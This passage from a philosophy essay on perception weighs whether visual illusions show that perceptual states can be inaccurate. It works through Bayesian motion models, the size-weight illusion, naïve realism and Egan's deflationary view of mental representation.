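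Rescorla considers such proposals biologically plausible, though none was well confirmed when he wrote in 2024. He also says that this research presupposes realism, since looking for priors in the brain would be a waste of time if there were none. But researchers only need to think that priors might exist to look for them, just as physicists searched carefully for the ether, which turned out not to exist.

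## Can illusions be explained without saying that perception is inaccurate?

Rescorla's argument needs realism about Bayesian models, which is hard to establish. Illusions seem to offer a shorter route to the same conclusion:

1. An illusion is an inaccurate percept.
2. Psychologists explain illusions.
3. So psychology posits perceptual states that can be inaccurate.

Many philosophers find this persuasive. Phillips (2016), in *Naïve Realism and the Science of (Some) Illusions*, quotes Michael Tye, who thinks that the simplest way to explain why a thing looks different from how it is is to say that the experience has a content. (The traditional "argument from illusion", which Brewer (2007), in *Perception and its objects*, sets out in order to reject, is different. It concludes that what we directly perceive exists only in the mind.)

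The step from 2 to 3 needs more support. Psychologists could explain why people respond as they do to certain stimuli, and call the responses illusions, without saying that anything is inaccurate. Whether they do depends on what they measure in their experiments and cite in their explanations.

### One rule for success and failure

Ganson and colleagues think a constraint has to explain failures as well as successes, as Gilchrist's anchoring rule does. The rule treats the highest luminance in view as white. The visual system needs such a rule because a patch of any luminance can look black, white or any grey in between, depending on its surroundings. Gilchrist and his colleagues argued in *An anchoring theory of lightness perception* (1999) that even the best earlier theories had no anchoring rule and could not account for the pattern of people's errors.

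The sheet reflects 60% of the light and the card reflects 20%. If white paper reflects 90% and nothing lighter than the sheet is in view, the rule assigns 90% to the sheet, and the 3 to 1 ratio then gives 30% for the card. Both should look too light by the same factor. If someone adds white paper to the scene, the rule gives the correct values for all three surfaces, which are 90%, 60% and 20%.

Other rules predict different errors. Radonjić and Gilchrist (2014), in *Lightness perception in simple images*, describe a rule that stretches a narrow range of luminances towards the 30 to 1 range between typical white and typical black. This rule would make the card look darker than 30%. Bressan (2006), in *The Place of White in a World of Greys*, proposes that the visual system anchors each region twice, to the highest luminance and to the luminance of its surround.

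The anchoring rule can be stated without mentioning accuracy. The same steps make the sheet look white whether it is white or grey, so what the viewer sees has the same explanation in both cases. Accuracy becomes relevant when psychologists ask which scenes the rule works in. It works in scenes that contain something white, but that claim makes sense only if the rule assigns the sheet a shade that it may or may not have. The explanation therefore relies more on the percept having an accuracy condition than on the percept being inaccurate.

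### Why faint patterns look slow

Faint patterns seem to move more slowly than bold ones, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) explains this and several stranger illusions with one model.

Many of these illusions involve the *aperture problem*. When a long straight edge moves, the image near it shows only the motion at right angles to the edge, because motion along the edge doesn't change the image. A grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) is therefore compatible with infinitely many velocities. Two gratings laid over each other make a plaid, and only one velocity fits both sets of stripes. People often see a plaid move at that velocity, but sometimes they see it move at closer to the average of the two gratings' apparent motions. Similarly, when a narrow rhombus moves horizontally, people see it move horizontally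 if its contrast is high and diagonally if its contrast is low. They see a fat rhombus's motion correctly at both contrasts. No single rule that earlier researchers proposed fits all these results.

Weiss and colleagues start from two assumptions instead: measurements of the image are noisy, and slow motions are more common than fast ones. They express the preference for slow motion as a prior, a bell curve centred on zero speed. In a simplified version with motion in one direction, let v be the measured speed, σ the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and σp the standard deviation of the prior. Then

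estimate = v·σp² / (σp² + σ²)

This is the same weighting rule as for the ridge that people saw and felt, except that a prior centered on zero replaces touch. Suppose that σp is 8 and a grating moves at 10 degrees of visual angle per second (deg/s). At high contrast, where σ is 2, the estimate is 10 × 64/68, or 9.4 deg/s. At low contrast, where σ is 6, it is 10 × 64/100, or 6.4 deg/s. The noise is greater at low contrast because the changes in brightness used to measure motion are smaller. In the model, cutting the contrast to a third triples σ.

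The same arithmetic explains the rhombus. Horizontal motion at 10 deg/s is the sum of two diagonal motions of 7.1 deg/s at right angles to each other. The edges of a narrow rhombus are nearly parallel, so they give good evidence about motion across them but poor evidence about motion along them. If σ is 2 for motion across the edges and 10 for motion along them, the estimates are 6.7 and 2.8 deg/s, which combine into motion about 22 degrees away from horizontal. A fat rhombus gives roughly equal evidence about both motions, so both estimates shrink by about the same proportion and the direction stays nearly horizontal.

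The full model has one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior. Weiss and colleagues set it by hand for each experiment and kept it fixed across that experiment's conditions. In their own experiment, three people moved a cursor to show the direction faint rhombuses of different widths seemed to move. The other data came from earlier studies. In one, a person saw certain plaids move about 55 degrees away from their true direction. In another, people who saw faint slanted lines often confused upward and downward motion. The model reproduces both results. No value of the adjustable number could make it predict that people see the direction of narrow rhombuses more accurately than that of fat ones.

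The model does less well with the speed of single gratings. People's judgments depend mostly on the ratio between two gratings' contrasts, but the model's predictions also change with overall contrast. Weiss and colleagues could improve the fit by adding a function that converts contrast into perceived contrast. They also had no direct evidence that slow motions are more common.

### What a match leaves open

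In an experiment on perceived speed, people compare two gratings, and the experimenter measures only the speeds at which the gratings look equally fast. With the numbers above, a low-contrast grating at 10 deg/s looks as fast as a high-contrast one at 6.8 deg/s, since 6.8 × 64/68 is also 6.4.

The match does reveal a false comparison, because people will say that a faint grating at 10 deg/s moves more slowly than a bold one at 10 deg/s. But it does not show which grating they see wrongly, or by how much:

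| Possible explanation | Bold grating at 10 looks like | Faint grating at 10 looks like | Bold grating that matches the faint one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-speed prior, no noise at high contrast | 10 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Slow-speed prior, with the numbers above | 9.4 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Slow-speed prior, stronger pull towards zero | 8 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| High contrast exaggerates speed | 14.7 | 10 | 6.8 |

In the last row, people see the faint grating's speed correctly and overestimate the bold one's, which no slow-speed prior would produce. So the claim that the faint grating looks 3.6 deg/s too slow comes from the model, and the match alone cannot support it.

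Other measurements can narrow the choice. Suppose tests of how finely people can tell speeds apart give values for σ of 2 and 6. The match then requires (σp² + 4)/(σp² + 36) to equal 0.68, so σp is 8. Stocker and Simoncelli, in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, used the variability of people's answers to infer both the noise and the prior. These estimates give the size of the error only if we accept the model as an account of the perceiver. At least here, then, the argument from illusion needs some of the same realism as Rescorla's argument.

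Does the word "misperceived" add anything to the match? A critic could say that low contrast simply weakens the speed signal to 68% of its strength at high contrast. That explains the match without mentioning inaccuracy. But it does not explain the rhombus, because weakening motion by the same proportion in every direction leaves the direction unchanged. The critic has to say why one part of the motion shrinks more than the other. Weiss and colleagues have an answer, which is that the evidence about that part is worse, so the preference for slow speeds has more influence on it. This answer treats the signals as evidence of speed and the result as an estimate that can be wrong. "Misperceived" adds little to the data, but the best explanation of the data so far posits a state with an accuracy condition. (Egan would say that the arithmetic does all the work here. And if a trained network reproduces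 a human illusion, its matches leave the same questions open.)

### The size-weight illusion

In the *size-weight illusion*, the smaller of two equally heavy boxes feels heavier when someone lifts them. This looks like evidence against Bayesian models, because larger things are usually heavier, and a prior that reflects this should make the larger box feel heavier. Some researchers therefore call the illusion "anti-Bayesian". People soon adjust their lifting force to the true weight, but the illusion remains, so lifting the larger box with too much force cannot fully explain it.

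Peters and colleagues (2016), in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, argue that the simple model leaves out density. In their first experiment, 30 people used identical handles to lift pairs of cubes 5 to 15 cm wide. The two cubes in a pair always weighed the same. People rated the weight of the right cube relative to the left, which was assigned a weight of 10. The illusion grew with the difference in size.

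In the model, the brain compares the hypotheses that the cubes are equally dense, that the smaller one is denser, and that the larger one is denser. In the simulations, these have probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 before lifting. A cube twice as wide as the other has eight times the volume, so at equal density it would weigh eight times as much, and feeling equal weights would be very surprising. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of feeling equal weights is 0.01 if the cubes are equally dense, 0.3 if the smaller is denser, and almost 0 if the larger is denser. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability of about 0.85 that the smaller cube is denser. The model also assumes that people expect a small, dense cube to be so dense that it outweighs the large one. This expectation shifts the estimated weights away from equality, so the smaller cube feels heavier.

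Peters and colleagues tested that assumption, contrived as it sounds. They told another 30 people that the smaller cube in each pair was denser, without saying by how much, and asked them to guess the weights without touching the cubes. For every pair, at least 20 of the 30 expected the smaller cube to be heavier. The participants lifted the cubes a day or two later, and those who had expected a bigger difference tended to feel a stronger illusion. The correlation was statistically significant for five of the six pairs.

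Another explanation may work equally well. In *Visual-haptic weight illusions are explained by efficient coding*, Bays (2024) proposes that the brain encodes common combinations of size and weight more precisely than rare ones. Combined with Bayesian estimation, this also predicts people's errors, apparently without assuming that the brain compares competing hypotheses about density. This alternative is a reason to be cautious about the particular credal states that Peters and colleagues posit. It is less of a problem for accuracy conditions, because both explanations treat felt heaviness as an estimate of weight.

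### Error in judgment

Burge rejects the view that seeing is a relation to the thing seen, which is often called *naïve realism*. Byrne and Green (2025), who also oppose it, say in *Whither Naïve Realism?* that it implies illusions never involve perceptual error. On this view, any error comes when someone misjudges what they see.

The philosopher Charles Travis reaches this conclusion from the way things look. As Shahmoradi (2016) reads him, his main idea is that how an experience seems cannot single out one content. A faint grating moving at 10 deg/s looks like a slower, bold grating, but it also looks exactly like what it is, a faint grating moving at 10 deg/s. If nothing in the experience singles out one of these contents, then perhaps the experience represents neither, and the viewer supplies the claim about speed. This is a good objection to inferring contents from appearances, but Weiss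 and colleagues do not do that. In their model, the estimate is about speed because the prior and the measurements are about speed, whatever else the grating looks like. Travis could still say, like McDowell, that the estimate belongs to the visual system and not to the viewer's experience.

In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because the fins on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. Brewer thinks that we simply see the lines, which have "visually relevant similarities" to a pair of unequal lines at different distances. These similarities make it understandable that a viewer would take the lines to be unequal, whether or not the viewer does. He likewise thinks that a piece of white chalk under a red lamp looks red because the light it reflects is like the light from red things in ordinary conditions.

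He also challenges anyone who thinks that the experience misrepresents the lines to say whether it represents one line as longer than it is, the other as shorter than it is, or both, and by how much. And he asks how the experience can represent the lines as unequal if it also represents their ends as being where they are, since no lines could have their ends in those places and be unequal.

A speed match leaves open the same question about gratings that Brewer asks about the lines. Measurements and a model can answer it for gratings, so the answer need not be arbitrary. There is no agreed answer yet for the Müller-Lyer figure, and Phillips quotes researchers who admit that they "have no idea" what causes the illusion. The impossible content may arise because the visual system estimates positions and lengths separately. Separate estimates can conflict, in which case at least one of them is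 wrong.

Brewer's own explanation is close to the psychologist Richard Gregory's hypothesis that the fins act as misleading signs of depth. Phillips reviews evidence against it. People see much the same illusion in solid figures that they view freely. The illusion also grows stronger when the fins are at extreme angles that people almost never see in ordinary scenes. Phillips thinks this evidence undermines Brewer's example but not his general approach.

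The general approach fits the chalk better than the grating. Under the red lamp, the chalk sends the eye the kind of light that red things send. But a faint grating at 10 deg/s and a bold grating at 6.8 deg/s send the eye different light, since they differ in both speed and contrast. The similarity arises only through the visual system's processing. Brewer would have to appeal to that processing to say what the similarity is, and the best model of the processing includes an estimate of speed.

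William Fish, another naïve realist, tries to find something in the scene that the viewer sees correctly. Byrne and Green use the example of a yellow sphere that looks red under purple light. On Fish's view, the sphere has a certain shade in relation to its lighting, and the viewer sees this shade but mistakes it for red. Craig French and Ian Phillips instead allow that experience depends on the way a person sees a thing as well as on the thing itself.

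Experiments may not be able to settle whether the error lies in perception or in judgment. Phillips illustrates this with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people can tell stimuli apart from the criterion they use to choose between answers. Suppose people have to classify lines of 5 and 7 cm as "short" or "long". Each line has a sensory effect that varies from trial to trial, and people answer "long" when the effect exceeds their criterion, which would naturally be the average effect of a 6 cm line. Studies of the Müller-Lyer figure found that the fins change how often people answer "long" but not how well they can tell the lines apart. People would give exactly the same answers whether outward fins increased each line's effect by the equivalent of half a centimetre or left the effects alone and lowered the criterion to the average effect of a 5.5 cm line.

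The researchers who ran these studies thought it obvious that the illusion is perceptual, so they preferred the first explanation. Phillips replies that even a shift in the sensory effect need not be a misrepresentation, because people may be responding to another length they see correctly, such as the distance between the tips of the fins.

The persistence of illusions is a problem for the view that the error lies in judgment. *Size Matters* notes that the size-weight illusion continues even when people know that the objects have the same mass. Someone who believes this does not judge the smaller object to be heavier. At most, they are inclined to judge that it is, and resist. Brewer can accept that, since he says only that a mistake would be understandable. But if this inclination varies predictably with size and is unaffected by what people know, it is hard to see how it differs from a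 perceptual state that is wrong about the weights.

### Doubts among vision scientists

Some vision scientists want to drop the concept of illusion. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, objects to defining illusions as departures from reality, because there are many realities a percept could depart from. In Edward Adelson's picture of a checkerboard, a dark square outside the shadow and a pale square inside it send the same amount of light to the eye but look very different. The percept is wrong if the standard is the amount of light, but right if the standard is the reflectance of squares on a real board.

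Rogers also discusses the Ames room, a lopsided room that sends the same light to a peephole as a rectangular one. He says we should ask why *rectangular* rooms look rectangular, and that the real shape of the Ames room is irrelevant. He is right about the explanation. The anchoring rule, likewise, gives the same explanation for why a white sheet looks white and why a grey one does. But the viewer of the Ames room still wrongly sees the back wall as facing them squarely.

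The problem of many realities can also be answered by judging a percept against the property it attributes. A theory that specifies what a state represents therefore also determines the standard of accuracy. For lightness, the standard is reflectance. In the model of Weiss and colleagues, it is the speed of the image in degrees per second, so the estimate may be right even if the driver misjudges a car's speed in metres per second.

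Rogers attributes other illusions to how the visual system works, or to artificial stimuli that lack the information it normally uses. For example, Irvin Rock and Deborah Wheeler showed people nine glowing discs, in three groups at different distances, in an otherwise dark room. People looked with one eye while moving their heads from side to side, and many did not see the real arrangement. Rogers calls this a perceptual "failure" and not an illusion, but failing to see the arrangement correctly is still inaccurate perception. He also says that vision scientists stop calling an effect an illusion once they can explain it. That may be true, but explaining why a perception is inaccurate does not make it accurate. His warning against generalising from artificial stimuli is more useful. It applies to faint gratings on a screen, although fog makes natural scenes similarly faint.

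The essay *Beyond Illusions* proposes counting something as an illusion only if people notice the discrepancy. It also claims that, for properties such as the slipperiness of a surface, perception is "not concerned with veridicality" and any answer will do if it does not interfere with everyday life. Yet it says that people make fundamental mistakes about slipperiness, which is a claim about accuracy.

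The neuroscientist Dale Purves doubts accuracy itself. On his *empirical ranking theory*, how a stimulus looks depends on how it ranks among those that people and their ancestors have met in similar surroundings. If 80% of the patches in such surroundings had a lower luminance, a patch will look fairly light. Its appearance is not an estimate of its reflectance, so it cannot be a mistaken one. (Donald Hoffman's interface theory also denies that perception aims at accuracy.)

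Purves's challenge is more serious than Rogers's because it offers a rival explanation. A defender of accuracy can reply that rankings are useful only because similar images usually come from similar surfaces. That may explain why a visual system would rely on rankings, but it does not show that what people see is an estimate. A better reply is to compare predictions. Weiss and colleagues derive the directions in which faint rhombuses and plaids appear to move from noise and a preference for slow speeds. Purves would need to derive them at least as well from the images people have seen.

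## Is representational content part of the theory or a gloss on it?

In the simplified version of Weiss and colleagues' model, a faint grating moving at 10 deg/s produces an estimate of 6.4 deg/s. It seems natural to say that the visual system has got the speed wrong. Frances Egan thinks such remarks are useful, but on her view they belong to an *intentional gloss*, which is talk of what a state represents that helps people use a theory without being part of it. If she is right, talk about error, however common in vision science, doesn't commit the science to accuracy conditions.

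Egan was already moving toward this view in her work on Marr in the 1990s. She has since developed it into a general account of cognitive science, most fully in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), which has drawn objections from several sides.

### The adder

Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, explains her view with a device that adds. With some invented voltages, one of its calculations might look like this:

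| | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| Vehicle types | B and C | E |
| Physical states | 2.1 and 2.8 volts | 5.2 volts |

The two mappings in her account of Marr connect the rows. The *realisation function* groups voltages into types of vehicle, and the *interpretation function* pairs each type with a number. The device computes addition if the states paired with any two numbers in its range cause it to enter the state paired with their sum.

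Egan is a realist about the vehicles. She compares them to genes, which biologists identify by what they do and not by every detail of their chemistry. She calls the numbers *mathematical content*, as opposed to *cognitive content*, which concerns things outside the device, such as edges or joint angles. The same adder could total prices in a shop or votes in an election, and both mappings could be specified without mentioning prices or votes.

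### The grating with and without a gloss

Egan's "theory proper" includes the mathematical function that a mechanism computes and the structures and processes that compute it. It also has an *ecological component*, facts about the normal environment that explain why computing this function is useful there.

For the grating, the function is the weighting rule, which multiplies the measured speed by 0.64 when the contrast is low. The structures would be groups of neurons. The ecological component would include the facts that slow motions are more common than fast ones, that faint patterns give noisier measurements, and that the activity of these neurons varies with the speed of the image. Egan thinks such a theory is enough to explain why a mechanism usually helps its owner see and why it sometimes fails.

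Saying that the neurons *represent* speed adds the gloss. The gloss connects the arithmetic to the original question of how people see motion, and it helps readers follow what happens from one stage to the next. It also varies with the purpose of the explanation. A biologist who studies a frog's place in its environment may say that a state in its visual system represents a fly, while someone who studies how the frog's eyes work may prefer to say that the same state represents a "small dark moving thing". Egan sees no further fact that would make one of them right.

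Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, makes the same point with a story about a textbook. Much as in Burge's thought experiment, a visual mechanism tracks edges on Earth, while its physical duplicate on another planet tracks shadows. A publisher wants one book for both markets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category covering both edges and shadows. The new book is no less scientific than the old one, but sales fall because readers on each planet now need an appendix to learn how edgedows relate to what they see.

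The story shows that people can describe what a state represents more or less broadly, and that convenience affects their choice. It does not show that the state represents nothing until someone chooses. Orlandi (2026) makes this objection in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, using the example of toads. We may be unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but it does not follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. The grating example supports Orlandi. People could disagree about whether the estimate concerns the speed of the image across the eye or of the grating across the screen, but on either reading, low contrast makes the estimate too slow.

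### Why talk of error proves little

If the adder gives 6 for 2 and 3, it has malfunctioned, and Egan allows that its output then misrepresents the sum. But an adder that works perfectly will still give a shopkeeper the wrong bill if someone types in the wrong price.

The faint grating is like the second case. The mechanism has not malfunctioned, since the function gives 6.4 for a measured speed of 10. Egan says the same about a shadow that someone mistakes for an edge in poor light. The mechanism performs its usual calculation, but in these conditions that is not enough for the task of seeing what is there. We call the result a misrepresentation because we have that task in mind.

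Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, adds that the gloss lets us sort the mechanism's runs into accurate ones and mistakes, depending on whether a state has its normal cause. The causes would be the same if nobody sorted the runs, so counting how often scientists write "error" or "misperceive" will not refute her. To refute her, someone has to show that an explanation gets worse when the talk of accuracy is removed, as in Burge's test for the thermostat.

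Egan's reason for expecting that nobody will manage this is less clear. In the same summary, she says that sciences which hope to provide a foundation for the study of the mind should not presuppose meaning. Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, objects that if scientific explanations may cite only causes from the outset, then science has not discovered that they lack content. In her *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan says she rejects the presumption that a theory of our cognitive capacities *must* treat them as representational. Rejecting that presumption is reasonable, but it leaves open whether some successful theories do treat them that way. Burge, who considers a naturalistic theory of content unnecessary, does not accept that a good theory must do without content.

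### What Bayesian models leave unspecified

Rescorla thinks Egan's account is false of Bayesian models. He says, in passages Egan quotes, that these models explain perceptual states by citing other perceptual states, and that they identify both by what they represent. On his realist reading, Weiss and colleagues' model describes the inner states that lead from an input of 10 to an output of 6.4, not only the pair of numbers.

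The point about inner states does not by itself count against Egan, because her theory proper includes structures and processes as well as the function. She replies that Bayesian models do not yet describe the system's causal organisation, even in the abstract way that the realisation function would, and as she puts it, "No vehicles, no representations." On her view, references to speeds or shapes are placeholders until someone describes the mechanism, and only then can we tell whether content is essential to the explanation.

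Weiss and colleagues don't identify any neurons, but a theory can posit something by its causes and effects long before anyone knows what it is made of, as geneticists did with genes. Egan also says that anyone who interprets a Bayesian model realistically must accept that the system computes something close to Bayes' theorem. If so, something in the visual system must function as the prior, and it is already fair to ask how the model identifies it. Egan's reply is stronger against a modeller who only wants to fit the data, but then the model posits no inner states for Egan and Rescorla to disagree about.

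### Degrees or minutes of arc

Rescorla also uses his point about arbitrary units against Egan. With a standard deviation of 8 deg/s, the curve for Weiss and colleagues' prior peaks at about 0.05. In minutes of arc per second, with 60 minutes to a degree, the standard deviation is 480 and the peak is about 0.0008. These are different functions on numbers, but changing the units doesn't change anyone's visual system, and on either scale the probability that the speed is within 8 deg/s of zero is about 0.68. Rescorla concludes that the purely mathematical functions are "artifacts of our measurement units", and that the psychological facts concern probabilities assigned to speeds.

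Egan finds this puzzling. She compares it to thinking that if we say a device adds, we are committed to saying it represents numbers in base ten.

Rescorla has a good answer available, because changing the unit changes the number, while changing the base only changes how the number is written. "12" in base ten and "1100" in base two stand for the same number, but 10 degrees per second equals 600 minutes of arc per second, and 10 and 600 are different numbers. If the visual system represented numbers, there should be a fact about whether it represents 10 or 600.

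The argument from units is a good reason to deny that the states are about numbers, but it does not show that they are about speeds, as Rescorla needs it to. Part of the mathematics stays the same when the units change, since the mechanism multiplies by 0.64 on either scale. Egan can say that the theory is committed only to that part, which is not specific to speed, since an estimate of weight could shrink by the same proportion.

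### Which function does the mechanism compute?

Egan keeps only mathematical content inside the theory. Facchin argues in *Troubles with mathematical contents* that it is just as indeterminate as the kind she leaves out. Suppose an adder accepts numbers from 1 to 9. Its states could instead stand for American presidents in order of office. When the adder takes 7 and 9 to 16, it also takes Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln. The vehicles and their causes are the same on both readings.

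Logic gates are a harder case because neither reading seems contrived. A gate that gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high means true, but "or" if high means false. A gate that turns high into low and low into high computes "not" either way, so we can know its function without knowing which voltage means true. The ambiguity remains in larger circuits. If the first gate's output feeds into the second, together they compute "not both" if high means true and "neither" if high means false.

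The same problem arises with the grating. If we pair each state with a speed in deg/s, the mechanism multiplies by 0.64. If we pair it with the base-10 logarithm of that speed, the mechanism subtracts about 0.19, taking 1 to about 0.81. Nothing in the causal process seems to determine whether the visual system multiplies or subtracts.

Egan's best response is the one in her summary, that there is little point in asking whether neural structures really represent particular vectors. According to Orlandi, Egan's book compares mathematical content to measurement. When we say that something has a mass of seven grams, we use a number to locate it on a scale, and we don't suppose that the object is related to the number 7 in some deeper way. On this approach, multiplying and subtracting are two descriptions of one causal process, and the description in terms of presidents is unnecessary. This deals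 with most of Facchin's cases, and with Rescorla's units too. The drawback, as Orlandi notes, is that mathematical content then hardly seems to deserve the name "content".

Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, describes a case that is harder to settle by comparison with measurement. A mechanical arm has pressure sensors on the left and right of its gripping surface, both wired to a gate. The gate is physically the same in two set-ups. In one, pressure raises the voltage, and "or" explains when the arm moves, since pressure on either side is enough. In the other, pressure lowers the voltage, and "and" explains the movement. Shagrir concludes, as he did with the visex, that content helps to determine the computation. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan spells out the threat that if content is a gloss, then a description of what the gate computes would be partly a gloss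 too.

One answer that fits Egan's view is that the two set-ups differ causally. Pressure raises the voltage in one and lowers it in the other, which we can say without claiming that the voltage represents pressure. This answer works for the arm. But Egan has also said that the mathematical description of a mechanism is neutral about its surroundings, and the description is not entirely neutral if facts about the sensors help determine whether a gate computes "and" or "or".

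### Finding the vehicles

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that content is indispensable to finding vehicles. Researchers begin with a guess about what some neural activity represents, use it to identify the vehicle, and then revise both. A neuroscientist looking for the mechanism behind the slow-speed illusion, for instance, might show gratings at various speeds and contrasts, record from many neurons, and look for activity that varies with speed. The neuroscientist may then decide that the timing of the spikes matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a population of cells rather than a single one. Mace and Roskies doubt that Egan can be a realist about vehicles while treating content as a gloss if scientists can find vehicles only in this way.

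Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, accepts most of this description. But she says the speed of a grating on the screen is an experimental variable, not a content, and that the causal relation between that speed and the neurons belongs to the theory. A provisional claim about what the neurons represent can help researchers find those neurons, but the finished theory doesn't need it.

Egan seems right about this. Researchers could find the metal strip in a thermostat by looking for a part that bends as the room cools, but finding it that way would not give the strip an accuracy condition. A commenter on her summary argued that the theorist starts from a capacity such as seeing or catching prey, and so needs an interpretation to decide which correlations matter. Egan replied that a description of what a theory has to explain can mention representation even if the explanation does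 not. The reply is fair, but much then depends on whether the ecological component can explain success at *seeing* without borrowing from the description of the task.

### Faces and dot products

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (*Philosophy of Science*), tries to refute Egan on her own terms, accepting two of her requirements for including content in a theory. The theory must sort states partly by their content, and something other than the researchers' convenience must determine that content.

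Heemskerk's example is a 2017 study of face recognition in macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (like the positions of the hairline and eyes) and 25 for its appearance (like the texture of the skin). Each cell's response depended on a *dot product*, which multiplies each of the face's numbers by one of the cell's weights and adds the results. If there were only one number of each kind, a face might have 3 for shape and 5 for appearance. A cell with weights of 2 and 0 would respond only to shape and give 6, while a cell with weights of 0 and 2 would respond only to appearance and give 10. Heemskerk argues that both cells compute the same function, so Chang and Tsao must be telling them apart by content.

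Egan could reply that they compute different functions, since one doubles the first number and the other doubles the second. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights, which come from what the cell responds to in the face. But Egan's theory proper includes facts about what cells respond to, so the example does not force her to add content.

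His criteria may be more useful than his example. He suggests that content belongs to a theory if researchers have a hypothesis about what the rest of the brain can decode from a state, describe the content in precise technical terms, and want to explain a capacity that involves dealing with something outside the organism. By this standard, "face" is a gloss even in Chang and Tsao's study, because they never define it technically, but their measure of shape is not a gloss.

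Weiss and colleagues' model meets the last two conditions, since it defines speed precisely and explains how people see moving things. It doesn't specify which later stages of processing read the estimate, or how, so Heemskerk's verdict would depend on evidence about mechanisms, much as Egan's does. A state could also meet all his conditions without having an accuracy condition. A thermostat comes close, because its circuit "decodes" whether the room is below 19 degrees and turns on the heating. Heemskerk shows how experiments could narrow down *which* outside property a state carries information about, but Burge and Rescorla also need a reason to say that the state can be wrong about that property.

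### Why a bias towards slow speeds helps

Egan's own ecological component is the best place to look for that reason, because it has to explain why multiplying a measurement by 0.64 is useful. Suppose that the speeds in someone's surroundings follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 8 deg/s, and that faint patterns add noise with a standard deviation of 6 deg/s. If the visual system used its measurements unchanged, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be 6 deg/s. Multiplying them by 0.64 reduces that error to 4.8 deg/s.

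The same calculation explains why the bias should change with the surroundings. Rescorla reports that the slow-speed prior shifts quickly when people see fast-moving stimuli. If the standard deviation of the speeds rose to 16 deg/s and the visual system kept multiplying by 0.64, its typical error would be about 6.9, worse than with no prior. The best multiplier would then be about 0.88, which would reduce the error to 5.6.

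These explanations depend on the difference between an estimate and a speed. We can subtract a speed from a pattern of neural activity only after pairing the pattern with a speed, and this pairing effectively gives the state an accuracy condition. Facchin argues similarly in a note that if someone's brain gets the square root of 75 wrong, the error does not explain why they fail to grasp a cup unless the 75 stands for something relevant, such as the cup's depth.

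Egan's suggestion about normal causes will not let her get the model's pairing from the causal facts alone. With the numbers above, a bold grating has to move at 6.8 deg/s, and a faint one at 10, to produce the state that counts as an estimate of 6.4 in the model. If we paired the state with its cause at high contrast, every bold grating would count as seen accurately, but in the model even bold gratings look slightly too slow.

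She could instead look at what the state does. If it controls how fast the eyes follow the grating, we can explain why the bias helps by saying that it brings the speed of the eyes closer to the speed of the grating. Both are physical speeds, so we don't have to say that anything inside the head is accurate or inaccurate. This would be a good explanation for a mechanism that controlled only eye movements, and talk of a wrong estimate would be the kind of gloss that Egan describes.

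Egan's position gets harder to defend if the same state also guides a hand to catch something and determines which of two gratings a person judges to be faster. She would then have to explain why one multiplier suits all three responses, even though a verbal answer has no speed to compare with the grating's. The obvious explanation is that each response depends on how close a single estimate is to the true speed. To keep content out of the theory, she has to find another explanation that predicts the same effects when contrast or surroundings change. Rescorla has to show that these responses share one estimate and don't each rely on a separate adjustment. Experiments could help, for instance by testing whether a prior that shifts during one task also changes performance in the others.

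## Is the function of vision to be accurate or to guide action?

Suppose a faint grating moves at 10 deg/s and the visual system estimates its speed as 6.4 deg/s. The difference is an error only if the estimate is supposed to match the speed. Watches are supposed to match the time because people use them to tell the time. If someone sets their watch five minutes fast to avoid missing trains, the watch is wrong, but the error makes it more useful. Nobody designed the visual system, so anyone who says it makes errors has to explain what standard it falls short of.

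Burge holds that perceptual systems have a *representational function*, which is to represent the environment accurately. He distinguishes this from their *biological functions*, the ways they help an animal survive and reproduce. If vision had only biological functions, a percept could be useful or harmful, but it would be much less clear why vision scientists should also call it accurate or inaccurate.

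### Errors that help

According to Springle's *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function* (2019), Burge separates accuracy from biological function because inaccuracy can help an animal survive and accuracy can be a drawback. He therefore rejects theories that define misrepresentation as a failure of biological function.

A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. A prey animal's visual system registers a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, which helps the animal survive. It is hard to tell such an animal from a cautious one that sees the distance correctly. Suppose that running away uses 1 unit of energy, that an attack does as much harm as losing 100 units, and that predators 30 feet away attack 5% of the time. The expected harm from staying put is then equivalent to losing 5 units, so an animal that sees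 the distance correctly should run too. To show that the animal gets the distance wrong, we would have to find the same mistake elsewhere in its behaviour, for instance when it judges whether it can reach a burrow between itself and the predator. The commenter adds that Adrienne Prettyman has described real cases in which systematic inaccuracies in human spatial vision help people tell things apart.

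These examples show that accuracy and usefulness do not always go together. They do not show that vision has the function of being accurate, because describing them already assumes that the animal's state is an estimate of distance. Burge's evidence for that function is the perceptual constancies.

### Temperature and cameras

In 1996 the philosopher Kathleen Akins attacked the idea that the senses exist to report what the world is like. Her main example was the sense of temperature. Springle explains that if its job were to report temperature, a slight warming should produce a slightly stronger response. Human temperature sensing instead systematically exaggerates some changes. Akins calls such senses "narcissistic" because they are concerned with how the world is affecting the animal.

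Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. The hand is a poor thermometer, but it may be a good guide to whether the skin is gaining or losing heat, and a state that indicated this could be quite accurate. When a state matches one property poorly, we may only have compared it with the wrong property.

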